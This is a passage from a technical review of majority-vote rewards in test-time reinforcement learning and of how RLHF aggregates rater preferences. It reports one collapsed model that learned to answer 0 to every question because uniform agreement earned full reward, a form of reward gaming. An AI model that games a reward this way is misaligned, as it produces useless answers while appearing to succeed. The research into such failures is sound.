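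Gains have been much smaller outside mathematics. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, applied TTRL to BAGEL-7B, a model that handles images and text, on 17 benchmarks. Its scores rose by an average of 0.59 percent of their starting value, compared with 0.41 percent from a majority vote among 32 answers without training. Kaya and colleagues note that open-ended answers can mean the same thing in different words, which leaves few matching answers for a vote to count.

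The gains may also not last. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) expect the reward to stay useful as long as the majority answer is more accurate than the model's individual answers. Training erodes that advantage, because when nearly all samples agree, the majority is no more accurate than any one of them. Wilson and colleagues cite this paper among several studies in which such rewards improved a model and then led to collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same for three Qwen models, whose voting accuracy dropped sharply during majority-vote training on a standard set of mathematics problems.

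*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a collapsed model. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B was asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. Its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the samples agreed.

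The single-question argument does not predict this, because it implies that the model settles on the most likely answer to each question, and 0 was probably not the most likely answer to both. The model had instead learned one response that produces agreement on any question, so transfer between questions can do harm as well as good.

### When a correct minority stops recovering

An average score can hide falling accuracy on individual problems, so *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed each problem through training, using three models and four mathematics benchmarks. In an analysis of two of those benchmarks, 44.5 percent of problems were ones the models could already solve and kept solving. The models learned to solve only 0.7 percent that they could not solve at the start, and their accuracy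 fell on 21.6 percent that they could.

The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8 percent of problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B was already reliably right on about three quarters of the problems, so its majority label was usually correct.

Among the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or answering less accurately, the correct answer won about 58 percent of the votes early in training. By the last third of training it won almost none, and Llama rarely recovered on problems where it had gotten worse. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the *correct-answer extinction window*. The majority answer changes often from one step to the next during this window, and these changes become rare before test accuracy visibly falls, which provides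 a warning sign that doesn't require labels.

The size of the damage is uncertain because some of the reported figures conflict. Llama's accuracy on the deteriorating problems fell by 63 percentage points on average, and no other large group of problems improved. If the deteriorating problems made up 53.8 percent of the benchmark, overall accuracy should have fallen by about 34 points, but the main results show it rising from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. The two measurements may come from different points in training. Until someone explains the difference, the evidence that some correct answers disappear is stronger than the estimate of how many do.

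Lin and colleagues propose a remedy called TTRL-Guard. It reduces the reward when a question's label is unstable, gives some reward to minority answers that receive at least a quarter of the votes, and skips many updates on questions whose label was once contested but has since settled. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
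|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.3 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
| TTRL | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| TTRL with a reward for minority answers | 27.6 | 44.1 | 59.5 |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |

The remedy beat ordinary TTRL for all three models. For Llama, it also cut the share of problems on which the model got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. The remedy's largest gain for Qwen2.5-7B was on the 2025 AIME, where accuracy rose from 15.6 to 24.1 percent, although that contest has only 30 problems. The method works best when a model starts out right 30 to 70 percent of the time, because there are few correct answers to protect below that range and they seldom need protection above it.

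Other remedies also try to limit the influence of doubtful votes. Wang and colleagues update the model less when changing a few samples could have changed the label. Their method matched or beat the strongest existing one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and trains the model to avoid answers it has marked as wrong. None of these methods can correct a wrong answer that nearly every sample shares.

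### How early votes decide the winner

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Race Is Decided Early!* why the majority answer is settled so early. When two answers start with similar shares, chance in the first few votes can put either one ahead. The reward then widens the lead, and later votes are too one-sided to reverse it.

In one simulation, a question has ten possible answers, two of which start well ahead of the rest. Each step samples eight answers. The answer that starts second most likely wins 30 percent of the time, and in most runs the last lead change comes long before either answer dominates.

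Hwang and colleagues derive a formula for that chance. In its simplest form, training adjusts each answer's raw score separately. If g is the gap between the two leaders' scores at the start, η is the size of the training step and σ measures the noise that the votes add, then

chance that the second answer wins = P(Z > g / (σ√η))

where Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. In the simulated question, the fraction on the right is about 0.52, which gives 30 percent. Cutting the step size to a quarter doubles the fraction to 1.05 and lowers the chance to 15 percent. Slower training therefore favours the answer that was more popular at the start, whether or not it is right.

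Answers in a real network share parameters, so lowering the score of a losing answer also changes the scores of the two leading answers. The score falls more for the leading answer that is more strongly linked to the losing ones. This can make the slightly less popular of the two more likely to win, regardless of which is correct.

The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, using three models from two families. They fixed their predictions of the winning answers before training began. These predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes, even when up to 64 questions shared the parameters.

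A question counted as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95 percent. In the question sets where training continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and no other answer later overtook the winner on any of them. The answers were single letters with no reasoning before them, which made the probabilities easy to calculate. Answers that follow a long chain of reasoning may behave less predictably.

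### Why wrong labels can cancel out

TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority accuracy by almost 19 points, which is hard to explain if a wrong majority can't be overturned. Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that each training step adds up the changes computed from every question in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own samples accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions accounted for the rest.

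A wrong label has little effect on its own question, and the effect of many wrong labels depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. Suppose each question contributes one unit of useful change and, because its label is wrong, four units of error. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of questions. In a batch of 16, the useful change and the total error are both about 16 units. In a batch of 256, the useful change is 256 units and the total error is about 64. But if all the errors point the same way, they total 1,024 units in the larger batch, four times the useful change.

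To find out which case applies, Wilson and colleagues calculated the update that each reward would produce from the same samples. They did this for three Qwen and two Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured agreement with a cosine, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Any batch of questions gives a noisy estimate of the best update direction, so two updates that used true labels on different questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84. After a correction for this noise, the cosine between the majority-vote update and the true-label update was between 0.99 and 1.02 for every model, with 1 well inside the margin of error. The majority vote's errors were about as unrelated to one another as those from a random reward.

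The cancellation helped even on questions with wrong labels. The researchers estimate that, in Qwen3-4B-Base's first training batch, the combined update made a correct answer more likely on 82 percent of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong.

They then tested the explanation by deliberately corrupting true labels. One version reversed rewards at random, and the other reversed the same share of rewards by a fixed rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, along with those for three rewards that use no true labels. Values slightly above 1 are due to chance.

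| Reward | Answers whose reward differs from the true one | Cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversals | 10% | 1.00 |
| Random reversals | 20% | 1.01 |
| Random reversals | 31% | 1.04 |
| Reversals by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Reversals by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Reversals by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Match with the majority answer | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Match with one randomly chosen sample | 19% | 0.96 |
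| Longer answers score higher | not applicable | −0.42 |

Reversing rewards at random shrinks the expected update but does not change its direction. If 30 percent of rewards are reversed, the expected update is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40 percent of its full size. Reversals that depend on length do not cancel, because they push the model in the same wrong direction on every question. When they affect 31 percent of rewards, they turn the update slightly away from the true direction, even though more than two thirds of the rewards are still correct.

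When a model is rewarded for matching one randomly chosen sample, each answer gets credit in proportion to how common it is. The cosine for this reward was 0.96, reliably below 1, so a general preference for common answers does shift the direction of training, but only slightly. A majority vote avoids most of this shift because it gives exactly the right rewards on questions where the majority answer is correct.

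### What true labels add

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base in two otherwise identical runs, one with majority labels and one with true labels. Each run lasted 20 steps, with 256 questions per step. They then tested both models on MATH-500, almost none of which appeared among the training questions.

The average accuracy of single answers rose almost as much with majority labels (23.7 percentage points) as with true labels (26.2). But the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7 percent to only 77.2 percent with majority labels, versus 84.5 percent with true labels. With the majority reward, the model mostly learned to give its existing majority answer more often, while with true labels it also learned to reach better majority answers.

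The model did correct some wrong majorities, however. Of the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those had a right one afterwards, about three times as many as would change through resampling alone. Fewer right majorities turned wrong than would have through resampling alone. The model had not trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on others.

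Training on majority labels still shifted the model toward popular wrong answers. At the start, the share of samples that matched the majority was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. This gap grew to 15 points with majority labels but stayed at 9 or 10 with true labels.

Even if every update points in the right direction, small errors can build up and make the model worse. In the nine steps the researchers examined, errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so the errors tended slightly to repeat. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap with training on true labels, which suggests that the remaining problem was not random noise within a batch.

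The training evidence is narrower than the evidence from comparing updates. It comes from one model trained for only 20 steps, and the majority-trained model's output became sharply more varied after step 15 for reasons the study does not explore. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. So gains over an untrained Qwen model, including those in the TTRL-Guard table, are weak evidence that the model learned anything from majority labels.

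### New questions and repeated ones

The two sets of results are consistent if the effect of a wrong label depends on how often its question is repeated in training. Wilson and colleagues trained on about 5,000 questions from a collection of 29,000 and tested the model on other problems. Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on fixed sets, some with only 30 problems, and measured accuracy on those problems. Hwang and colleagues also trained repeatedly on the same questions.

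Repeating questions matters because a wrong label causes the same error each time it returns. Suppose every round includes ten wrong labels, each adding one unit of error in an unrelated direction. After 100 rounds of new questions, the thousand errors add up to about √1000, or 32 units. If the same ten questions return in every round with the same wrong labels, the errors add up to about √10, or 3.2 units, per round, and 316 units after 100 rounds. In practice the growth slows, because a question no longer affects training once all the model's samples agree on the wrong answer.

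This explanation is an inference, because the studies also differ in their models and in how they measure success. But it agrees with Wilson and colleagues' prediction that true labels will matter most when training repeats the same questions until errors build up.

The researchers make the same prediction for mistakes that recur across questions. A model that always applies the same false rule of grammar or law would make the same mistake on hundreds of questions, and a larger batch would only repeat it, whereas a slip in one algebra problem has little in common with a misread diagram in another. They created such shared errors artificially with their length rule, but did not test a subject in which the model itself had a widespread misconception.

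Two models may give the same wrong answer to one question, which weakens a vote between them, even if neither model's errors lean in the same direction across many questions. Earlier evidence that different models choose the same wrong answers therefore does not establish whether a model's errors lean in one direction. The model that answered 0 to every question is closer to the dangerous case because it made the same error each time.

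### Adding a reward for novelty

A majority-vote reward also causes problems when a question has several good answers. Suppose a model gives three valid answers 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. The reward treats half of these valid samples as mistakes, so training eliminates two of the three answers. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses this setting, where training has to identify correct answers while preserving the less frequent ones.

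One response is to reward unusual answers as well as agreement. The minority reward in TTRL-Guard is a cautious example. Used without the other two changes, it raised average accuracy over ordinary TTRL by 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points in the three models. But an answer needs a quarter of the votes to earn this reward, so even a high-quality answer would almost never qualify if the model gave it only 10 percent of the time. The method also protects wrong answers that meet this threshold as readily as right ones.

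Zhang, Yao and colleagues replaced the vote with CoVo, a method that divides each solution into steps and checks which of the sampled final answers the model gives the highest probability after each step. A solution scores well if its own final answer is the most probable after most steps and no other answer is the most probable late in the reasoning. CoVo then combines the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, but gives no extra credit for how many there are. A minority answer can therefore earn the highest reward if the reasoning leads to it steadily. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a correct solution's own answer was the most probable after 82 percent of steps on average, compared with 24 percent for an incorrect solution.

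CoVo adds a *curiosity bonus*, which is larger when the model takes steps to which it assigned low probability. A penalty keeps a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating the bonus. The bonus is meant to keep the model producing different answers, since a reward based on comparing answers is useless once they are all the same.

The bonus made little difference to accuracy. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it improved all seven test scores, but six of the gains were smaller than one percentage point. The seventh was five points, or two problems, on a contest where each problem counts for 2.5 points. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the bonus improved four scores and lowered three. CoVo as a whole did not clearly outperform an ordinary majority-vote reward either. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2 percent with CoVo and 67.8 percent with TTRL. However, Zhang, Yao and colleagues report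 that CoVo's reward stayed accurate for longer during training.

Rewarding novelty without any measure of agreement or consistency hurt performance. When Llama was trained on the curiosity bonus alone, its accuracy on the science test GPQA fell from 30.8 to 19.6 percent, and its score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 15.7 to about 8 percent. Qwen scored lower on all seven tests than the untrained model did when answering without worked examples.

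## Does training on pooled preferences exaggerate the majority's taste?

Preference training takes its target from people who compare pairs of answers, not from the model's own answers as a majority-vote reward does. In theory, the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), greatly exaggerates the majority's preference. If 60 percent of raters prefer one of two responses, RLHF can train a model to give that response 98 percent of the time. Whether this does harm depends on why the other 40 percent disagreed, since they may have made a mistake or may want something different.

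### From a 60 percent majority to 98 percent

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a score r. It assumes that raters prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

p = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The raters' odds of preferring response 1 are p/(1 − p), which equals exp(r₁ − r₂). The difference between the two scores is then the logarithm of the odds. If 60 percent prefer response 1, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the scores differ by ln 1.5 = 0.41.

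Training then maximises the model's average score minus the KL penalty. If q₀ is the share of response 1 in the reference model and q is its share after training, the quantity to maximise is

q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂ − β [q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

At the maximum, a slight change in q makes no difference. That condition gives ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + (r₁ − r₂)/β, or, without the logarithms,

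trained odds = reference odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

If the reference model gives both responses equally often and β is 0.1, training turns the raters' odds of 1.5 into 1.5¹⁰ = 57.7. The trained model then gives the preferred response 98.3 percent of the time.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent formula and reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The formula also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The table uses the formula with a reference model that gives both responses equally often.

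| Raters who prefer the response | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.5% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 67% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' proportions, and with a larger β it stays closer to the reference model. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The formula describes the end point of ideal training. If a developer stops early, the model's share falls somewhere between the reference share and the share in the table.

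The response that the majority prefers may be one the reference model rarely gives. If the reference model gives it only 1 percent of the time, a 60 percent majority at β = 0.1 raises its share to 37 percent. Preference training therefore exaggerates the majority-preferred answer, which can displace the one the reference model gives most often. But a response that the reference model gives once in a million times would reach only 0.006 percent.

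### When exaggerating the majority improves answers

Suppose the two responses are solutions to a mathematics problem and only one is right. Each rater independently recognises it 60 percent of the time, so the other 40 percent of choices are mistakes. A model that gives the right solution 98 percent of the time is about as accurate as a majority vote of 101 such raters. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves more generally that if a reward model's scores equal the true acceptability of each answer, training never lowers the probability that an answer meets any given threshold of acceptability.

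The same arithmetic also amplifies mistakes that raters share. If 60 percent prefer the wrong solution, the model gives it 98 percent of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) formally distinguishes independent errors, which shrink as developers pool more ratings, from a shared shift, which persists in the reward model and changes the trained model's odds. Raters' liking for familiar or agreeable text could cause such a shift, but the size of the effect in real systems is unknown.

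Suppose 60 percent of users like short explanations, 40 percent like long ones, and the difference is only a matter of taste because both kinds are correct. A model that gives short explanations 98 percent of the time has almost eliminated a valid alternative without making its answers better.

Suppose 60 percent of users prefer one kind of answer and 40 percent prefer another. If the model doesn't know who is asking, giving each kind in proportion would satisfy 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of users, while nearly always giving the majority's kind would satisfy almost 60 percent. Variety helps users only if they can see several answers, ask for another, or tell the model what they want.

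### Giving variety its own weight

Slocum and colleagues trace the exaggeration to the KL penalty. The penalty rewards entropy, which favours varied answers, and penalises text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Both effects have the same weight, β, so lowering β to let the model move further from the reference also weakens the reward for variety.

Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy a separate weight, α. For two responses, the ideal result is

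trained odds = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (raters' odds)^(1/α)

With equal reference odds and β at 0.1, a response that 60 percent of raters prefer gets a share of 88 percent when α is 0.2 and 60 percent when α is 1. Doubling α relative to β has the same effect on the ideal distribution as raising the temperature of complete answers to 2. Raising the ordinary temperature instead flattens the probabilities for every token, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. In one example, a model trained with DPO kept reusing the same name in two-sentence stories about a doctor. At a token temperature of 1.4, its stories varied more, but some turned into nonsense.

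Slocum and colleagues tested the trade-off between quality and variety by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a public set of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures. Soft Preference Learning did better than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine pairs, and better than every other sampling method they tried on six. Several measures used another language model as the judge.

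Math problems are a firmer test because a solution is right or wrong regardless of what raters prefer. The researchers sampled 128 solutions per problem from models based on Mistral-7B. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10 percent when all 128 attempts counted. It needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

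Preserving the mix of raters' preferences helps a model with hard problems. Suppose 60 percent of the solutions that raters prefer use one method and 40 percent use another, but only the less common method solves a particular problem. A model that has exaggerated the majority's share to 98.3 percent has only a 16 percent chance of trying the other method at least once in ten attempts, compared with 99 percent for a model that keeps the 60–40 split.

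DPO also made the model overconfident on multiple-choice questions, and a higher α reduced this without lowering accuracy much. But moderate values of α gave the best results, and quality fell when α was high enough to reproduce the raters' proportions. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the ratings may be the reason. Raters of the HH-RLHF data disagree 37 percent of the time, and if much of that is random error, giving extra weight to the majority filters some of it out.

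### Preference collapse

The reference model can also distort the result, even when β is 1. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer one of two responses, but the reference model chooses it only 10 percent of the time when it gives either. Multiplying the odds gives (0.1/0.9) × (0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.17, so the trained model chooses the majority's response about 14 percent of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this distortion *preference collapse*, in which the trained model almost entirely disregards minority preferences, though in this example the majority loses. An uneven reference model shifts the result toward the response it already favoured, while a small β shifts it toward the one most raters prefer.

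Xiao and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B start out favoring some responses over others. They generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain much of this, because each extra token lowers a response's probability. And because the same opinion can be worded in many ways, a model can strongly favor one text over another without favoring the opinion it expresses as strongly.

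They replace the KL penalty with a *matching regulariser*, which adds the negative logarithm of a response's probability to its score. The average of this added term is the entropy of the model's responses. The ideal model then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the response's original score, so if 60 percent of people prefer one of two responses, the model produces it 60 percent of the time.

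This regulariser would also spread probability over countless meaningless responses if it were applied to every possible string of text. Xiao and colleagues therefore use it only for responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and keep a KL penalty for the rest. They measured how far each trained model's odds between pairs of responses departed from the reward model's odds. The remedy cut that distance from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

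These figures measure agreement with the reward model, which could itself be wrong about quality. At β = 0.1, the version that best matched Llama's reward model reduced the distance from 1.53 to 1.33, but average response length nearly doubled, from 131 to 256 tokens. Measured entropy did not rise. Better matching therefore did not clearly make the text more varied or better.

Switching from KL to another measure in the same mathematical family would not remove the bias, and stopping early only reduces it. Later work starts with the goal of matching a distribution. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) derives three training methods from this goal and proves how quickly their error shrinks as preference data grow. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that the goal is stricter than maximising reward, because a model can earn a high reward even after its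 outputs have collapsed.

### What a single reward model leaves out

Entropy bonuses and matching regularisers change how a model uses the reward scores. Those scores already lack some information, because a single reward model cannot record who preferred what.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *MaxMin-RLHF*, using film reviews. A simulated majority of raters wanted positive reviews and did not care about length, while a minority wanted concise reviews and did not care whether they were positive. The two preferences were compatible, but GPT-2 trained on the pooled ratings produced very positive text and ignored conciseness. The researchers also proved that a reward model's minimum error for a group grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the ratings shrinks.

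Chakraborty and colleagues proposed fitting several reward models, inferring from the data which ratings belong together, and then training the language model to maximise the score of the worst-served group. They took this rule from egalitarian ethics. It protects minorities but ignores the size of each group, so it may make the model much worse for most users to make it slightly better for a few.

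A pooled reward model does not always side with the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the others.

Suppose sixty of a hundred locals rank the routes to the hospital, from best to worst, as tram, bus, footpath, and the other forty rank them as bus, footpath, tram. The tram beats each alternative 60 percent of the time, so its average is 60 percent. The bus beats the tram 40 percent of the time and the footpath every time, so its average is 70 percent. The bus therefore gets the highest score, although most people prefer the tram. If the developers leave out the footpath, the tram wins 60 to 40.

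Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand the system have a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, the sixty tram supporters could pretend to like the bus least, which would lower its average to 40 and leave the tram with the highest score, 60.

Borda count favours the bus here because nobody ranks it last, and the bus may well be a good compromise. Borda count works less well when a minority has much more at stake, because the comparisons record which answer each rater chose but not how much the choice mattered. In an example from the same paper, an assistant advises students on applying to college, and most of the raters come from wealthy families. They slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students. Training on their choices removes information that poorer students need to work out how to afford college.

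Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree. In their experiment, the method detected that one set of raters had judged helpfulness and another harmlessness. Penalising answers with a wide range of scores made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to prompts designed to get around safety training.

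### How far average satisfaction can fall

Even a method designed to satisfy users on average can fail badly if comparisons are all it has. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user values each answer somewhere between 0 and 1. A user chooses answer x over answer y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−s(u(x) − u(y))))

where u is the user's value for an answer and s measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At s = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x 99.3 percent of the time. A method's *distortion* is the highest average value that any permitted model could deliver, divided by what the trained model delivers, in the worst case.

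Suppose one fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other four fifths value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With s at 5, A wins about half of its comparisons, because the minority almost always chooses it and the majority rejects it only 62 percent of the time. Comparisons between the other answers are also even. The data look the same as if every answer were equally good, but A's average value is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08.

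The loss arises because choice probabilities level off. The minority cares ten times as much as the majority does, but its choices are only about four times as far from 50–50. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

At s = 5 this is 2.53, so even the best method can guarantee only 39 percent of the highest achievable average, no matter how many users take part.

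Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee. Without a limit on how far the model may move from the reference model, its distortion at s = 5 can exceed 2.53 but never 6.42. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with s. In the example that Gölz and colleagues construct, most comparisons involve a well-liked answer that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model learns mainly how the other answers compare with that one, and it ranks them wrongly against each other. The limit prevents the trained model from switching to the well-liked answer, so it has to choose among the others.

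These are worst cases, and the exponential result depends on a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. Their analysis also applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices. The top model there may not be the most useful on average.

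*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for an output distribution that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted distribution. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the guarantee still holds with a KL penalty if the method is compared only with models that stay at least as close to the reference model. But the guarantee is for the average over the whole population, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that it does not extend to particular groups of users.

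Nash learning can also exaggerate the majority's taste. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers and there is no KL penalty, its solution is to give that answer every time, because any mixture of the two would lose to it in more than half of comparisons.

### When raters accept several answers

Raters who must choose one of two answers cannot report that both are fine. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed that restriction in a study of 20 Malaysian participants. Three language models each answered 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants judged whether each response was acceptable on its own, and could accept all of them or none.

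On 85 of the prompts, or 79 percent, at least two responses met the majority threshold of two acceptances out of three. Selecting a single winner would discard the other acceptable responses. Malaysia's independence date is one example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Training with a reward model that scores one date higher would teach a model to leave out the other.

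The 79 percent figure follows almost entirely from the participants' readiness to accept answers, so it is not in itself evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. They marked 65 percent of all responses as acceptable. If every rating had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons, which Chua and colleagues illustrate with a few examples, are stronger evidence of distinct viewpoints. When the researchers required all three participants to agree, 21.5 percent of prompts had more than one accepted response, slightly above the 18 percent that independent ratings would produce.

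The sample was small and did not represent Malaysia. Chua and colleagues think their figure is probably too low, because they assigned prompts at random and some participants may not have recognised a regional viewpoint. They also did not train a reward model, so the study measures what a single-winner rule would discard rather than what a trained model loses. Even when a majority accepts two answers, one could be clearer or more accurate, and favouring it would then improve the output.

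### Pooled or personalised preferences

If people want different things, a model could learn what each of them wants. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, because the average user may not exist. An expert and a beginner need different explanations, and an explanation pitched between them may suit neither. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30 percent for personalised models over non-personalised ones on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text generation.

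A small simulation in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) gives weak support to the same conclusion. Its simulated raters preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model predicted 46.9 percent of their choices, while separate reward models predicted 67.9 percent. The pooled model did worse than a coin toss, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of separate models. Each of the three groups had 20 raters, so the study tested the effect of mixing opposed tastes rather than of a majority outvoting a minority.

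The case for pooling is strong where there is a shared standard. If raters judge independently and are right more often than wrong, Condorcet's theorem gives a reason to pool many people's judgements rather than rely on the few that one user can supply. A common standard also lets outsiders audit a model and hold its developer to account. Gârbacea accepts that personalised models could manipulate people more effectively, reinforce their existing beliefs and require intimate data about them.

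As a compromise, Gârbacea proposes personalising style, tone and level of detail, keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone, and allowing personalisation on value-laden topics only with safeguards. This comes close to separating taste from quality, but value-laden topics are where people are most likely to disagree about which is at stake.

Developers can also keep pooling preferences but change which raters they include. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes selecting or reweighting raters to match the population's demographics. Exaggeration makes the choice of raters matter more. If a better sample reduced support for a response from 60 to 45 percent, its share at β = 0.1 would fall from 98 to 12 percent, because training would then exaggerate the new majority's preference.

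Personalisation has the same limitation when one person's preferences vary. A user who wants a short answer on 60 percent of occasions would get one 98 percent of the time from a personal reward model trained at β = 0.1, unless the model could distinguish those occasions from the rest.

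## Do raters and users reward familiar or agreeable answers over better ones?

Preference training amplifies raters' preferences, so even a slight preference unrelated to quality can change a model a lot. People may prefer text that sounds familiar, which would push a model towards popular answers. They may also prefer answers that agree with them, which would push it towards whatever each user already thinks, popular or not.

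### Typicality bias

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the term *typicality bias* for raters' tendency to favour familiar-sounding text when quality is equal. They base the idea on older psychology findings, including that people come to like things they have seen repeatedly and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better.

To put the bias into a formula, they use the reference model's probability for a response as a measure of how typical it is:

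reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Under the KL penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β). The bias contributes exp(α log(reference probability)/β), which is the reference probability raised to the power α/β. So

trained probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, and raters see no difference in quality between them. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so training squares the shares and rescales them to about 78, 20 and 2 percent. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the bias is in the ratings it learns from.

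Training can still favor a better answer over a more common one. A is six times as common as C, so the bias adds α × ln 6 to A's reward relative to C's. With α and β both at 0.1, that is 0.18, the same advantage A would have if 54 percent of raters preferred it. If more than 54 percent would choose C on merit, C becomes more likely relative to A despite the bias. Typicality bias therefore matters most where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes or stories, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a tie-breaker. In those cases the model loses variety, but the average quality of its answers need not fall.

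### How strong is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α, a measure of how well the probability a language model gives each response predicts which one raters find more helpful. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Increasing how typical a response was relative to the other in its pair, from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above, raised its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

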